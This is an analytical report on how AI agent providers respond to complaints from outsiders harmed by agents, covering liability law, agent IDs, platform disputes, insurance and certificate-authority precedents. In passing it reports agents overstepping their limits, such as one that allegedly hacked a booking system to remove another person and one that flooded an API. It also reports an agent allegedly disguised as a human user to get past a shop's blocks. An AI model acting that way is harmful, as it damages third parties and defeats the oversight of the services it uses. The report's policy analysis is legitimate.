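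Chan would support a larger government role if evidence emerged that private systems were failing. For complaint handling, that evidence may never emerge by itself, because providers appear to publish no response times. The monitoring Chan suggests includes tests of whether users can control their agents and whether systems work together, and surveys of where organisations use agents, but none of it measures what happens when an outsider complains. Adding a few test complaints would be cheap and would fit Chan's preference for gathering evidence before regulating.

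### A simple model of the provider's choice

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose customers' agents would cause *H* dollars of harm a month if nobody responded to reports. A team of *a* analysts prevents a share 1 − exp(−*ka*) of that harm, where *k* measures how effective an analyst is. Each analyst costs *c* dollars a month. The provider bears only a share *s* of the harm, through legal claims, lost business and damage to its reputation.

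The provider wants to minimise its own monthly cost, which is *sH* exp(−*ka*) + *ca*. A little more staff saves it *skH* exp(−*ka*) per analyst and costs it *c* per analyst, so it keeps hiring until the two are equal. That gives

*a* = ln(*skH*/*c*) / *k*,

or no analysts at all if *skH* is at most *c*. The best level for society comes from setting *s* to 1, because then the provider counts all of the harm.

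Let *H* be $500,000, *k* be 0.2 and *c* be $10,000. The first analyst averts about 18% of the harm, and each further analyst averts about 18% of what is left. Fractions of an analyst represent part-time staff.

| Share of harm the provider bears | Analysts hired | Harm averted | Remaining harm per month | Remaining harm plus staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for society) | 11.5 | 90% | $50,000 | $165,000 |
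| 50% | 8.0 | 80% | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 50% | $250,000 | $285,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

When a provider bears 10% of the cost of harm, a first full-time analyst would cost $10,000 a month and prevent about $91,000 of harm. The provider would save only $9,100 of that, so it hires nobody. Raising its share from 10% to 20% averts half of all the harm, while raising it from 50% to 100% averts only another tenth. If the real situation is similar, a provider's behaviour can improve a great deal before it bears the full cost.

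The model can also include the loss of paying customers. Suppose that averting all the harm would cause the provider to lose customers worth $50,000 a month, and that averting part of it would lose a proportionate amount. A provider that bears 20% of the harm can save at most $100,000 by averting it, and the lost business halves that saving. It then has the same incentive as the provider in the bottom row, so it hires nobody.

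The model treats *H* as known and steady, although real harm may come mostly from rare, severe incidents. It leaves out the cost of suspending innocent customers and the possibility that a firm response makes other customers more careful. It also assumes that the first analyst is the most useful, although a team may achieve little until it has log-search tools and somebody on duty at night. Finally, it assumes that only the provider responds, although the API company might stop some floods more cheaply with a query limit. Tsoy uses a different curve for the benefits of safety spending, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed in a 2002 model of investment in computer security. A different curve would change the numbers in the table, but a provider that bears less of the harm would still have less reason to hire.

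### How liability sets the provider's share

The law can raise *s* by making the provider pay for harm, but a victim must first identify the provider, bring a claim and win compensation. Suppose a quarter of victims identify the provider, half of those bring a claim, and the claimants recover 80% of their losses on average. The provider then pays for 10% of the harm, and in the model it hires no analysts. If every victim could identify the provider, its share would rise to 40% and it would avert 75% of the harm. Better attribution would therefore improve providers' incentives even if the law stayed the same.

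Some harms are too small for anyone to pursue. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person is very unlikely to sue over a missed class, so the provider would probably pay no damages even if a thousand similar incidents occurred.

When a victim does sue, the claim is most likely to be for negligence. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on makers of AI that the courts consider socially useful. A plaintiff would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. In California, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss, according to the Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill on AI liability.

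Whether a claim is against a customer or a provider, it is difficult to show that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and its user cannot foresee them all. The retailer could argue this about the retry loop, and the provider could do so with more justification. But once the provider has received a detailed complaint, it can no longer call the flood a surprise. Providers are therefore most exposed to negligence claims when they have received a good report and done nothing. This might also give them a reason to make reports harder to submit.

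Haykel identifies other obstacles. Several companies may have contributed to an agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to say who caused the harm. There are also few agreed standards for developing and running agents, so a court has little to compare a provider's conduct with. For example, there is no agreement on how many hours a careful provider should take to answer a complaint about a flood.

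The victim's own fault can also reduce what it recovers. If the API company loses $50,000 and a court finds it 20% at fault for setting no query limit, it would recover $40,000 in most American states. It would recover nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, where any fault by the plaintiff defeats the claim.

Under California's AB 316, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the law takes effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another party. The law does not mention companies that only host a model, so a provider running somebody else's model might argue that the rule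 does not apply to it.

Product liability depends on the product's defects instead of the company's carelessness. American courts have usually classed standalone software as a service, which these rules don't cover. Haykel thinks this treatment is harder to justify for agents because they act on the world directly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that legal scholars have also proposed claims for unjust enrichment, in which a court takes away profits made unfairly at others' expense. Such a claim would do little in the price monitor case, because the provider's profit from the retailer is probably much smaller than the API company's loss.

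The European Union will go further with its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and the law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims as a result. Software counts as a product, and Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software sold as an online service among the products covered.

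Several of the directive's provisions would help a stranger:

- A manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect by pointing out that it arose after release, if the cause was a missing safety update that the manufacturer could have supplied.
- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
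- The company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

The disclosure rule partly addresses the worry about damaging records, since withholding a log can now hurt a provider more than producing it. But the rule covers only evidence the provider still has, so one that deleted its logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose. Even then, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents acting on other companies' platforms, addresses deletion more directly. It proposes making providers responsible for failing to keep required logs.

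The API company could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A person could have a claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs, but a business whose service slowed down for a day would have to rely on national negligence law.

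A provider's contract with its customer may disclaim responsibility for what an agent does, or require the customer to cover any claims against the provider. The API company never agreed to those terms, so they do not by themselves remove its right to sue. They may still weaken the provider's incentive to prevent harm, because the provider can make its customer pay. Tsoy finds a similar outcome in a version of the model where the provider is liable for accidents, presumably because the parties can shift the cost through the fee.

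*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic analysis of accident law, which would place liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that bears no liability is likely to do too little. In the example, the retailer can set a retry limit, the API company can limit queries, and the provider can act on the complaint. All three need some reason to act, which is also an argument against making the provider pay for everything.

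### Copyright law and Cox v. Sony

A provider may know that a customer is breaking the law and still keep the account open. In US copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 addresses such cases by giving online services a safe harbour from liability for users' infringement if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A widely used version of the safe harbour also requires a system through which copyright owners can ask the service to remove material (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

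On paper, Cox's policy was to send warnings, then suspend service, and after 13 notices it could cut a subscriber off. But an earlier court decision had denied Cox the safe harbour for the period in dispute, because Cox had no reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A jury then ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for infringing 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 for each. With damages on that scale, a provider would lose far more by keeping an infringing subscriber than it would earn in monthly fees.

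The US Supreme Court overturned the result on 25 March 2026. It held that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement, and an internet connection has many lawful uses.

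All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, disagreed with the majority's reasons. Sotomayor would have allowed for liability for aiding and abetting, but thought Cox was not liable because of an "informational gap". The notices identified the connection used to infringe, but not the person who used it. That connection might serve a household, a university residence or a smaller internet company with thousands of customers.

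The ruling covers only contributory liability for copyright infringement, so it doesn't decide whether an AI provider was negligent towards the operator of an API that an agent flooded with requests. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make copyright cases against AI companies over their users' infringement harder to win. Under other laws, the differences between an AI provider and Cox could matter. An AI provider can often read the customer's requests and the model's replies, so it can know more about how its service is used than Cox could. Its model also helps choose the agent's actions, whereas Cox only carried traffic.

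How a provider charges could also affect its liability. Under a separate copyright rule, called vicarious liability, a company can be liable if it profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it. The appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. But a provider that charges for each unit of text its model processes earns more as an agent does more. A copyright owner might argue that the provider therefore profits directly from an agent's infringement, though a court could respond that it charges the same rate for lawful work.

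Sotomayor's main objection was that the ruling weakens internet providers' incentive to act against repeat infringers. Congress had offered them protection from liability in return for reasonable action, but a company that faces no liability anyway has little need for that protection. In her view, Cox is now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions. The majority replied that the safe harbour provides a defence and does not create a duty. How far internet providers cut back, if they do, will suggest how much of their effort came from fear of liability rather than other motives.

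Proposals to offer AI companies a safe harbour face the same difficulty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models if they accept oversight by private bodies. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be covered. But if a customer caused harm by misusing an agent, the provider would be liable for almost none of it. The provider's incentive to answer a stranger's complaint would then depend largely on whether the private body required a prompt response and checked that it happened.

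## How can services, business customers and insurers put pressure on providers?

A provider that faces little legal risk may still lose money if websites block its agents. People pay for agents largely because agents can use other companies' services to do things like compare prices, book a table or post a message. A shopping agent is worth much less if the big shops refuse it. Service operators can therefore make access depend on how a provider behaves, including how it responds to their reports. This is a form of demand-side pressure, which means conditions set by parties that a provider or its customers need. Business customers and insurers can also apply it.

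### The early case for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of this argument. It proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session, its own ID, linked to documentation and any past incidents. In one scenario, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. Each service blocks the agent and uses the ID to notify the provider. The provider sees several reports about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down and tell its user.

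If the retailer's price monitor flooded four companies, each could cancel its own access key, but nobody would know that the four floods came from one source. With an ID, the provider would receive four matching reports, which are harder to dismiss as one company's mistake.

Chan and colleagues briefly acknowledge that providers might not respond to these notices, but the incentives they discuss are for showing an ID. Service operators could require one in the plugins that connect agents to their services, or set lower rate limits for agents without one. Large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents, and governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. These measures would help a notice reach the right provider, but the provider could meet every condition and still leave the notice unread. To change that, a service operator also has to attach a consequence to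 how the provider responds.

### From identifying an agent to getting an answer

An ID is of little use if others can copy it, and any program can put a false name in its requests. Web Bot Auth, a method the internet company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, uses digital signatures to prevent this. Whoever runs the agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the service uses the published key to check the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has set up a working group on the method. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in 2025.

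If a provider hosts the whole agent, a service can tell from a valid signature whom to contact. But the price monitor runs on the retailer's own server, so the retailer would hold the key and the signature would identify the retailer. If the retailer never set up signing, the service would have no signature to trace. A companion proposal lets the owner of a key publish a contact address, but does not require anyone to reply.

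Service operators can also tell agents which channel to use and how fast to act. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small file in which a website states what agents may do. The file can forbid clicks on certain buttons, require a person's confirmation, point agents to an API, or set a limit such as ten posts an hour. Software that controls the agent's browser can check the file before each click and block anything it forbids. Broader rules, such as a ban on messaging strangers, are written in ordinary language and are less reliable because they depend on the model to follow them. A published limit might have stopped the price monitor's flood of retries if they went through software that checked the file rather than through a separate script.

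Compliance with the file is voluntary by design. Marro and colleagues expect many developers to comply anyway, because websites would have less reason to block agents that do. Once common tools obey the file by default, developers would have to make a deliberate effort to ignore it. The file is modeled on robots.txt, a 1994 convention for telling web crawlers which pages to leave alone. The main search engines follow robots.txt, but many data scrapers ignore it. A website could use its rules to demand a reply within 24 hours, but the demand would reach the agent and probably not its provider.

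Visa and Mastercard launched programmes for shopping agents in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses Web Bot Auth signatures to help shops recognise agents that Visa has approved, and Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a payment token tied to its customer's permission. Shoppers can dispute purchases through the card networks' existing procedures, which have deadlines. Those procedures only cover payments, so they don't help a company whose API an agent has flooded with requests or a software maintainer whom an agent has insulted.

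Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An independent registry would link each registered agent to a responsible person or company and give it a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but others could ask the registry to trace it. A service could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for details such as the underlying model, the provider's name and the limits of the agent's authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and disclose them only through legal process.

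This scheme could trace the person responsible even if an agent switched between several providers' models, as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh did. But neither that person nor any provider would have a duty to answer a report, and legal process is a slow way to stop an ongoing flood. The identifiers are also "pairwise", which in identity systems usually means that each service sees a different one. That protects privacy, but four flooded companies could not tell that they were complaining about the same agent unless the registry linked the identifiers.

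| Measure | What it gives a service | Duty to answer reports |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | The instance that is acting, and its provider | None |
| Web Bot Auth | Proof of who holds the key behind a request | None, though a contact address is possible |
| Permission manifests | A standard way to publish rules for agents | None |
| Card networks' programmes | A way to recognise approved agents and customers' permissions | Only in payment disputes |
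| Registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues | A way to trace a responsible person or company | None |

Service operators would have to add the duty to respond to their own terms for agents. The terms could require providers to maintain a monitored contact, send a first reply within an hour while harm continues, and report the outcome within a week. An operator knows when it sent each report and when the traffic stopped, so it could measure the provider's response time without the provider's help. Several large operators could publish these response times, which providers do not publish themselves.

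A service could start with a small penalty, such as halving a provider's request allowance after a late reply, and cut off all access after repeated failures. Signatures let the service block one provider without blocking others. But a block would affect every customer of that provider, including those whose agents did nothing wrong, which is a good reason to reserve it for persistent failures.

### How much the threat could change

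In the model of response effort described earlier, a provider that bears 20% of the harm hires 3.5 analysts and prevents half of the harm. If the threat of losing access raises its share to 60%, it hires about nine analysts and prevents 83%. The remaining harm falls from $250,000 a month to about $83,000.

Services would have to make a substantial threat to raise the share by 40 percentage points. Potential harm in the model is $500,000 a month, so a provider that ignored every report would have to expect to lose $200,000 a month in business. The expected loss would fall proportionately as the provider dealt with more reports. If the provider thought there was only a one-in-four chance that services would carry out the threat, its share would rise to 30%, and it would hire 5.5 analysts and avert two-thirds of the harm.

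The threat must also depend on how the provider responds, because a service that blocks every agent gives providers nothing to gain by responding. In this model, it also helps little if services only protect themselves. Suppose that query limits halve the potential harm to $250,000. For a provider that bears 20% of the harm, the first analyst would save no more than the analyst's cost, so the provider hires nobody and $250,000 of harm remains, as much as before. As long as a provider employs anyone, it adjusts its staff until the remaining harm equals *c*/(*sk*), which does not depend on the potential harm *H*, so better defences by services would only let it employ fewer people. A real provider would not adjust so exactly, but it may well reduce its own efforts if others do more of the work.

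### When a provider can ignore the threat

A provider with millions of customers would hardly notice losing access to one small API company, but small services can gain leverage by acting through a company that filters traffic for many of them. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots after concluding that Perplexity used disguised crawlers to evade websites' bans. Perplexity disputed this. Such a decision affects a provider across many websites at once, but it also gives one filtering company a lot of power over who may use the web.

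Shops may not want to refuse agents. According to Marro and colleagues, many e-commerce platforms are trying to attract them, and arrange their pages so that agents will recommend their products. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 81% of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping, and 42% would let it do all their shopping in at least one product category. A shop that blocked a popular agent over an unanswered complaint could lose sales to a competitor. Websites funded by advertising lose less by blocking agents, because showing adverts to an agent has little value. But this gives them a reason to block agents however well a provider responds to complaints, so their blocks do little to improve providers' responses.

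An agent can also pass as a human visitor. Chan and colleagues suggested that services could ask for an ID from any visitor that failed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, but they noted that software was getting better at passing these tests. A signature makes an honest agent easier to block and complain about, so providers have a reason not to sign unless services treat unidentified automated traffic worse than signed traffic. Strict conditions for identified agents could also lead some of them to disguise themselves. People who run models on their own machines have no provider to issue an ID, so a strict rule might force them to use a provider.

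### Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta

Large platforms have a lot of leverage over agent providers, but they may use it against competitors. In November 2025 Amazon, which has its own AI shopping tools, sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's account, browse products and start a purchase. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its shop. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

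Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's technical barriers. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also complained of privacy risks, a worse shopping experience and the cost of filtering agents' visits out of the figures it uses to charge advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon had suffered no real harm. It called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

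Both companies' arguments have merit. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a person cannot report the agent to the right provider, so widespread use of Perplexity's approach would undermine any reporting system. But Amazon would have a commercial reason to keep Comet out even if Perplexity answered every complaint within minutes.

In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's shop. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's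 computers and that the assistant was a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject that interpretation.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort. A court might also rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop directly from its provider's servers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals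 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the August ruling stands.

Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its users. Such terms are a weaker threat to the agent provider, because the customer is the one who agreed to them. But contract claims can succeed against a company that accepted the terms itself. Ropes & Gray point to LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's site. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the anti-hacking law but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent ban based on its user agreement.

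Amazon has since relied more on contract and technical blocks. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant deciding whether to take orders through a delivery app.

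Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, thinks there is no easy answer because website operators need the power to keep out attackers but tend to claim more than they need, and ordinary people could break a contract without realising it. Amazon asked both companies to leave, and neither could regain access by handling complaints better, which is a problem for incident response. A platform's safety conditions would be more convincing if it published them in advance, applied them to its own agents and readmitted any provider that met them.

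### What business customers can demand

A business can set conditions before it signs a contract, when the provider most wants the sale. It could ask for a named contact, deadlines for responding to incidents, a minimum period for keeping logs, and figures on how quickly the provider answers outsiders. Providers' standard terms offer much less. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A retailer paying $2,000 a month could normally recover no more than $24,000, however much damage an agent did to its business.

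Large buyers can probably negotiate better terms, although they have few providers to choose from. Three providers account for more than 80% of business use of the underlying models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for an AI insurance market (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

However, buyers mostly negotiate to protect themselves. The retailer has no reason to pay extra for its provider to suspend the retailer's own account faster. Some buyers even make oversight harder by choosing agreements under which the provider keeps no logs by default, presumably for confidentiality.

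The buyers that can put the most useful pressure on providers may be organisations whose websites agents also visit. A busy online marketplace that spends millions on AI models could use its contract to require the provider to respond promptly when it reports other customers' agents. Governments could do the same, since they also buy AI services and run websites that agents use. A small API company has no such contract to bargain with, but it could benefit if the provider used the same staff and procedures to handle everyone's reports.

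### Insurers

Insurance gives a company other than the victim a financial interest in how an incident turns out. But much of the risk from agents now falls under general policies that don't mention AI, an arrangement the industry calls silent coverage. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't ask how its policyholder manages it. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

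Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, standard wording has allowed American insurers to leave generative AI out of general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed exclusions of their own. A business without cover may take more care, since it would have to pay for any damage itself. But if the damage exceeds what the business can pay, the victim bears the rest. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive and often narrow. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, and so has an interest in the market's growth.

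An insurer that offers a dedicated policy has reason to ask detailed questions. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to examine incident response plans, logs, rate limits and arrangements for a person to take over from an agent, with tests repeated every few months. They also want insurers to provide specialists who can isolate a faulty agent or restore an earlier version, much as cyber insurers run 24-hour hotlines for break-ins. Such a hotline would help a provider that needs to reach the retailer at night.

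Insurers could reward good answers with lower premiums. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security. An analyst in the model above costs $120,000 a year, so a 25% discount would pay for one only if the premium were at least $480,000. Insurers have more influence where a business cannot trade without cover, because they can insist on a response plan.

Cyber insurance offers mixed evidence that pressure from insurers works. In a survey of German businesses, losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that insurers' requirements help. But companies that buy insurance may already have been more careful, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers reduce harm.

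Most of this pressure would fall on the customer. The retailer's insurer might ask the retailer about its retry limit, but would have no contract with the company hosting the model. Trout and colleagues hope that providers will share data with insurers, such as which tools a policyholder's agents call and how often they hit a rate limit. That data could reveal a runaway loop before anyone complained. For now, however, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because one fault at a major provider could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The exclusion protects insurers from ruin, but it also removes their financial reason to press for fixes that only the provider can make.

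A liability insurer also pays only when somebody makes a successful claim. If the API company never discovers who flooded it, the retailer's insurer loses nothing and has no reason to want a faster response. The API company's own insurer could help more. If it covers the lost business, it can usually take over the company's right to sue whoever was responsible. It may have the lawyers and patience to pursue claims that a small company would drop, so providers and their customers would pay for a larger share of the harm.

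### Deposits that back a promise

Hua and colleagues propose to do without an insurer. Despite its name, their "verifiable agent insurance" pays claims from the provider's own money. It is meant for a provider that runs the whole agent, and works as follows:

1. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as that the agent will email only people on a certain list. It sets a payout and places a deposit on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly change.
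2. As the agent works, software records each use of a tool and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. Any later change to the record will no longer match the fingerprint.
3. A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a claim and puts down a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails.
4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which checks it and decides the claim.

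If the record is late, missing or altered, the user wins the claim. A provider that ignores a claim or deletes its logs therefore loses the payout. This rule penalises silence far more directly than the access schemes do.

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. The software found a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed some of the agents to record details, such as the user's permission, in a standard form. The software raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without violations.

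The overall figures overstate how well the software works. In 427 of the 709 runs, the violation was a planted attack, and Hua and colleagues had written promises with the known attacks in mind, including one that banned a specific phishing link. The software caught more than 90% of these attacks. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, which is probably a better guide to everyday mistakes, it caught only 18% of the violations, or 60% after the changes.

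The price monitor's provider could promise to limit the number of requests it sends, since the system supports limits on how often an agent acts. But if the agent had started a separate script, the record would show the command and not the requests that followed. The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software honestly. A dishonest provider could empty the deposit by breaking the promise in its own sessions and claiming the payouts, although users could see that the money was gone.

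The bigger obstacle for strangers is that claimants must be parties to the session and the provider must have registered them in advance, so the API company would not qualify. A large marketplace could avoid this problem by admitting only agents whose providers had registered it as a claimant, but a small API company would struggle to insist on that.

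## Has pressure from business partners worked in other sectors?

A company that controls access to a whole market can set terms for almost any business that needs that market, whereas a small API company can't do this to a large AI provider. Browser makers, email services and card networks have all used such control to make other businesses prevent or clean up harm to third parties. Researchers have also tested a milder kind of pressure, publishing rankings of organisations whose computers send spam. Only the ranking studies include randomised experiments, so in the other cases something other than this pressure may explain part of the change.

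### Browsers and certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the site's digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The bank gets this certificate from a company called a certificate authority. Each browser has a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. If an authority is not on the list, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a full-page warning, so an authority that the main browsers reject can sell few certificates to public websites.

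A certificate authority has much the same conflict of interest as an AI provider. It earns money from website owners, while much of the harm from a bad certificate can fall on the website's visitors. Revoking a certificate, which means cancelling it early, annoys the website owner, who has to install a new one.

The rules for handling complaints come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of browser makers and certificate authorities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed the current procedure for complaints, and people at two certificate authorities endorsed it, according to the CA/Browser Forum (2018). It works as follows:

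1. The authority publishes a contact for problem reports in a standard place in its policy documents.
2. Somebody who finds a faulty certificate sends a report to that contact.
3. Within 24 hours, the authority tells both the reporter and the customer what it has found, and works with them to set a date for revocation.
4. The authority revokes the certificate within 24 hours if the fault is serious, such as a compromised secret key, and within five days if the certificate merely breaks the forum's technical rules.

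The forum itself cannot punish anyone. *What are the Baseline Requirements?*, a guide from the certificate authority Sectigo, explains that browsers enforce the rules by refusing to trust authorities that break them. Authorities must also disclose their own violations and let the public ask questions about them.

In March 2024, Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust at first kept issuing certificates with the same fault and declined to revoke the existing ones. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link did not affect security, and that mass revocation would hurt its customers. It also proposed changing the rule. After heavy public criticism, it agreed to revoke the certificates.

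Entrust was also late in answering the reports. It took just under 26 hours to confirm the fault and about 43 hours to post a preliminary report, when the limit was 24 hours. It missed the deadline on a related report because a support specialist did not recognise it as a problem report. By 1 May, weeks after the five-day limit had passed, it had revoked only 55% of the certificates. Mozilla lists similar failures going back to 2020, when Entrust promised to warn customers about revocations on time and to explain any delays.

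Wilson (2024), writing for Mozilla, publicly asked Entrust for a credible plan by 7 June. Entrust's first reply was poorly received, according to Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024). On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, "unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress after incidents. Certificates issued before 12 November would keep working until they expired, which gave customers time to move to another certificate authority. Apple and Mozilla took similar steps later that November, according to *The Entrust Distrust*, a guide by Entrust's competitor DigiCert.

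Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive told customers the events had "no security implications". If that is true, Google's decision is even more relevant to AI agents, because Google was punishing poor responses to incidents rather than damage from the incidents themselves.

It is less clear that the threat makes authorities respond quickly. In May 2024, before Google's decision, *Revocation Timelines* (Wilson, 2024) noted "numerous incidents" of late revocation. After the decision, DigiCert also revoked some faulty certificates late. Google's Chrome team had heard that several of DigiCert's major customers could not replace theirs within the required 24 hours. Commenters on Mozilla's *DigiCert*, a public record of the incident, objected that authorities make the same excuses every time. In May 2025 Google announced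 that from August it would stop trusting new certificates from two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). Entrust's punishment had evidently not made every authority follow the rules. The best test would be to compare average response times before and after the Entrust decision, but there seem to be no published figures.

Some delays have good reasons. Wilson lists hospitals' medical devices, banks and transport among the systems that a sudden revocation might affect, but the rules allow no exceptions. Tim Hollebeek, a DigiCert employee giving a personal view, argued that nobody can know in advance whether a customer will manage to replace a certificate in time (Hollebeek (2024), in *Feasibility of a binding commitment to revoke before issuance*). An AI provider would face a similar problem if it had to suspend an agent that a hospital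 relied on.

### Google, Yahoo and bulk email

In October 2023 Google announced new rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo adopted similar ones. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders did not secure their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. The rules took effect from February 2024. Lilley (2025), in *Gmail's enforcement ramps up*, summarises what a bulk sender has to do:

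- authenticate its messages in three ways, which together let Gmail check that a message really comes from the domain it names;
- let recipients unsubscribe with one click;
- keep its spam rate below 0.3%, so that fewer than three recipients in a thousand mark its messages as spam.

Gmail began with mild penalties, slowing down mail that broke the rules and returning an error code that named the requirement the sender had failed, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Lilley reports that in November 2025 Gmail began rejecting more mail, temporarily or permanently, from senders who still did not comply. Senders therefore had time and instructions to fix the problem before losing access to Gmail's users.

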